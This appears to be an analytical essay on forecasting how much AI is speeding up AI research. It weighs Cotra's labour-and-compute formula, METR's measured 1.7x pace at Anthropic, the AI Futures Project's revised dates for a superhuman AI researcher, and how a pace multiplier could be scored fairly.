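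The calculation starts from the range of four to nine times that Cotra derives from a doubled pace, then adjusts for improvements getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this difficulty and kept progress steady. At a doubled pace, researchers use up the easy ideas faster while their numbers grow at the old rate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that the required gain after several months is around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

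A sceptic can reject several of the assumptions, starting with the doubling itself. If algorithms and compute normally contribute equally to progress, and labour and compute contribute equally to finding better algorithms, then small differences in overall pace imply large differences in labour. The table leaves out the last step, in which ideas get harder to find.

| Overall pace due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
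|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The second assumption is that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. In Cotra's formula, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If *a* is the speed-up in algorithms and *c* is the ratio of experiment compute to its old trend, the speed-up in labour is *a*²/*c*. A threefold speed-up in algorithms needs nine times the labour if *c* is 1, but only 4.5 times if Anthropic doubled its experiment compute relative to trend.

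The formula also assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take only about five times the labour, and with a weight of 30% it would take 39 times. Someone who thinks experiments impose a hard limit on progress will reject the formula altogether, because it allows enough labour to make up for any shortage of chips.

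Cotra notes that the result of 10 is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement adds little support to Cotra's estimate. The Anthropic figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR called it very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in coding. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

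### How the forecasters revised their model

Cotra's formula helps explain why the August forecast was too low. At the time, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the gain over coding without AI was doubling every five months. On that trend, coding would have been about 2.5 times as fast three months later. Even if all research labour had sped up that much, the formula gives an overall pace of only 1.3 or 1.4. An overall pace of 1.7 requires labour to speed up four to six times. Either AI was helping researchers more than Kokotajlo thought, or extra labour produces more progress than the formula predicts, or METR's estimate is too high.

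Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that they had underestimated AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and the others expected it later. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They checked this with several methods.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
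| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each added index point | July or December 2027 |
| August simulation, keeping only runs that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

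The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, because they all use evidence from the same recent period, mostly from one company. An error in that evidence would shift most of the dates together.

The last method needs particular caution. It runs the simulation many times with different settings and keeps only the runs in which AI's speed-up matches METR's figures. Kokotajlo's settings gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or above, so the February date comes from runs that were very unlikely under those settings. In the median case, AI already matched a typical human researcher's judgement about experiments by September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later. The filter treats 1.7 as exact, and giving some weight to runs with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4 would move the date later still.

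Lifland and colleagues considered wrong settings and faults in the simulation's structure as possible explanations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is nearly an Automated Coder. Until they identify the fault, a filtered version of the same simulation is weak evidence about what happens next. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the simulation, but most of them leave out further acceleration from automation.

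The group had graded overall progress as slower than in *AI 2027*, yet by November it estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the second covers only one quantity, which *AI 2027* treats as the driver of the takeoff. Unless critics and supporters agree beforehand on which measure to score, each side can reasonably cite the result that favors it.

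### Sceptical readings

Some people thought the forecasters had revised too much. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but had become less comfortable with that position by the time of *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.

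This matters because a company can't keep moving chips to experiments forever, whereas better AI might keep producing better researchers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, but its details on bottlenecks were redacted, so outsiders can't calculate how much the extra experiments contributed. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

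Tadepalli also argues that the assessment tests only half of the AI Futures Project's forecast, the half about AI that automates AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this could happen, but expect progress towards AI that matches top experts in every field to stall because data from other fields is hard to collect. A doubled pace at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about the stall. This seems right, so the measurement should change forecasts for a SAR more than forecasts for TED-AI.

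Mowshowitz thinks the revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, because past measurements are noisy and small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot. Mowshowitz also argues that people who were surprised should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since AI companies had already been reporting faster progress. This argument would be stronger if the companies had published evidence that outsiders could check.

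### What a usable pace multiplier needs

Organisers would need to choose a baseline before scoring forecasts against a yearly pace multiplier. METR compares the current pace with March 2024 to October 2025, but Cotra describes it as a comparison with the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that development was twice as fast as a year earlier. If progress rises from 10 points a year to 20 and stays there, a multiplier with a fixed baseline stays at 2, while one that always compares with the previous year falls back to 1.

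Anthropic's safety policy uses another baseline. Its threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI automation plausibly explains the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Cotra thinks the company has crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. With estimates this close to 2, a small change of baseline could reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, so organisers should ask for a full distribution over the multiplier.

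Forecasts also need a fixed index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more agentic coding, in which AI works through a task on its own, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch AI's index more. A breakthrough in either area would therefore change the two indexes by different amounts. The resolution criteria should specify the benchmarks, the assumption about task difficulty, and whether to date a model from its release or from when staff could first use it. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing the maximum, so the criteria also need a rule for adding harder benchmarks without changing earlier results.

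Organisers need a separate rule for how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. If AI causes 80% of a doubling in research pace, its contribution is a 1.8-fold speedup when the shares are added and 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74-fold when they are multiplied. The 80% is a guess, and its uncertainty matters more than the choice between these two methods. A better method would be to randomly assign similar research projects to teams with either the latest AI or a year-old version, and compare their results. Few companies would want to slow half their teams, so organisers may have to score the overall pace and treat attribution as a separate question with wider ranges.

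The measurement must also continue even if a company wants it to stop. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and another company might withdraw all access. Organisers could then fall back on scores of publicly released models instead of voiding the question, provided they announce this fallback before anyone forecasts.

Finally, someone other than the measurer should be able to check the evidence. Publishing it immediately could help competitors, but a company could agree to release it after a year or two, or let a second evaluator repeat the analysis in private. Without such an arrangement, forecasters will partly be predicting METR's judgement, as they do when a panel settles a question.

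### What the multiplier leaves unscored

A multiplier of 2 doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Suppose the baseline pace was 10 points a year and the pace is now 20. Over the next year, the pace could stay at 20, grow exponentially to 40, or fall linearly to 10. The index would then rise by 20, 29 or 15 points, giving yearly multipliers of 2, 2.9 and 1.5. All three are within the range of METR's estimates, which vary from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices.

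Repeating the measurement would help more than that range suggests. An error in the baseline affects both years' multipliers equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. If both also use the same index, a ratio well above 1 would favour forecasters who expect acceleration to compound, while a ratio below 1 would favour those who expect it to run out, perhaps because ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters can already put probabilities on the ratio for October 2027.

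Measuring the effect on the economy requires other data. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Someone who thinks organisations set the pace of economic change can accept that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast and still expect ordinary economic growth for decades, because the multiplier would be the same even if no other company had changed how it works.
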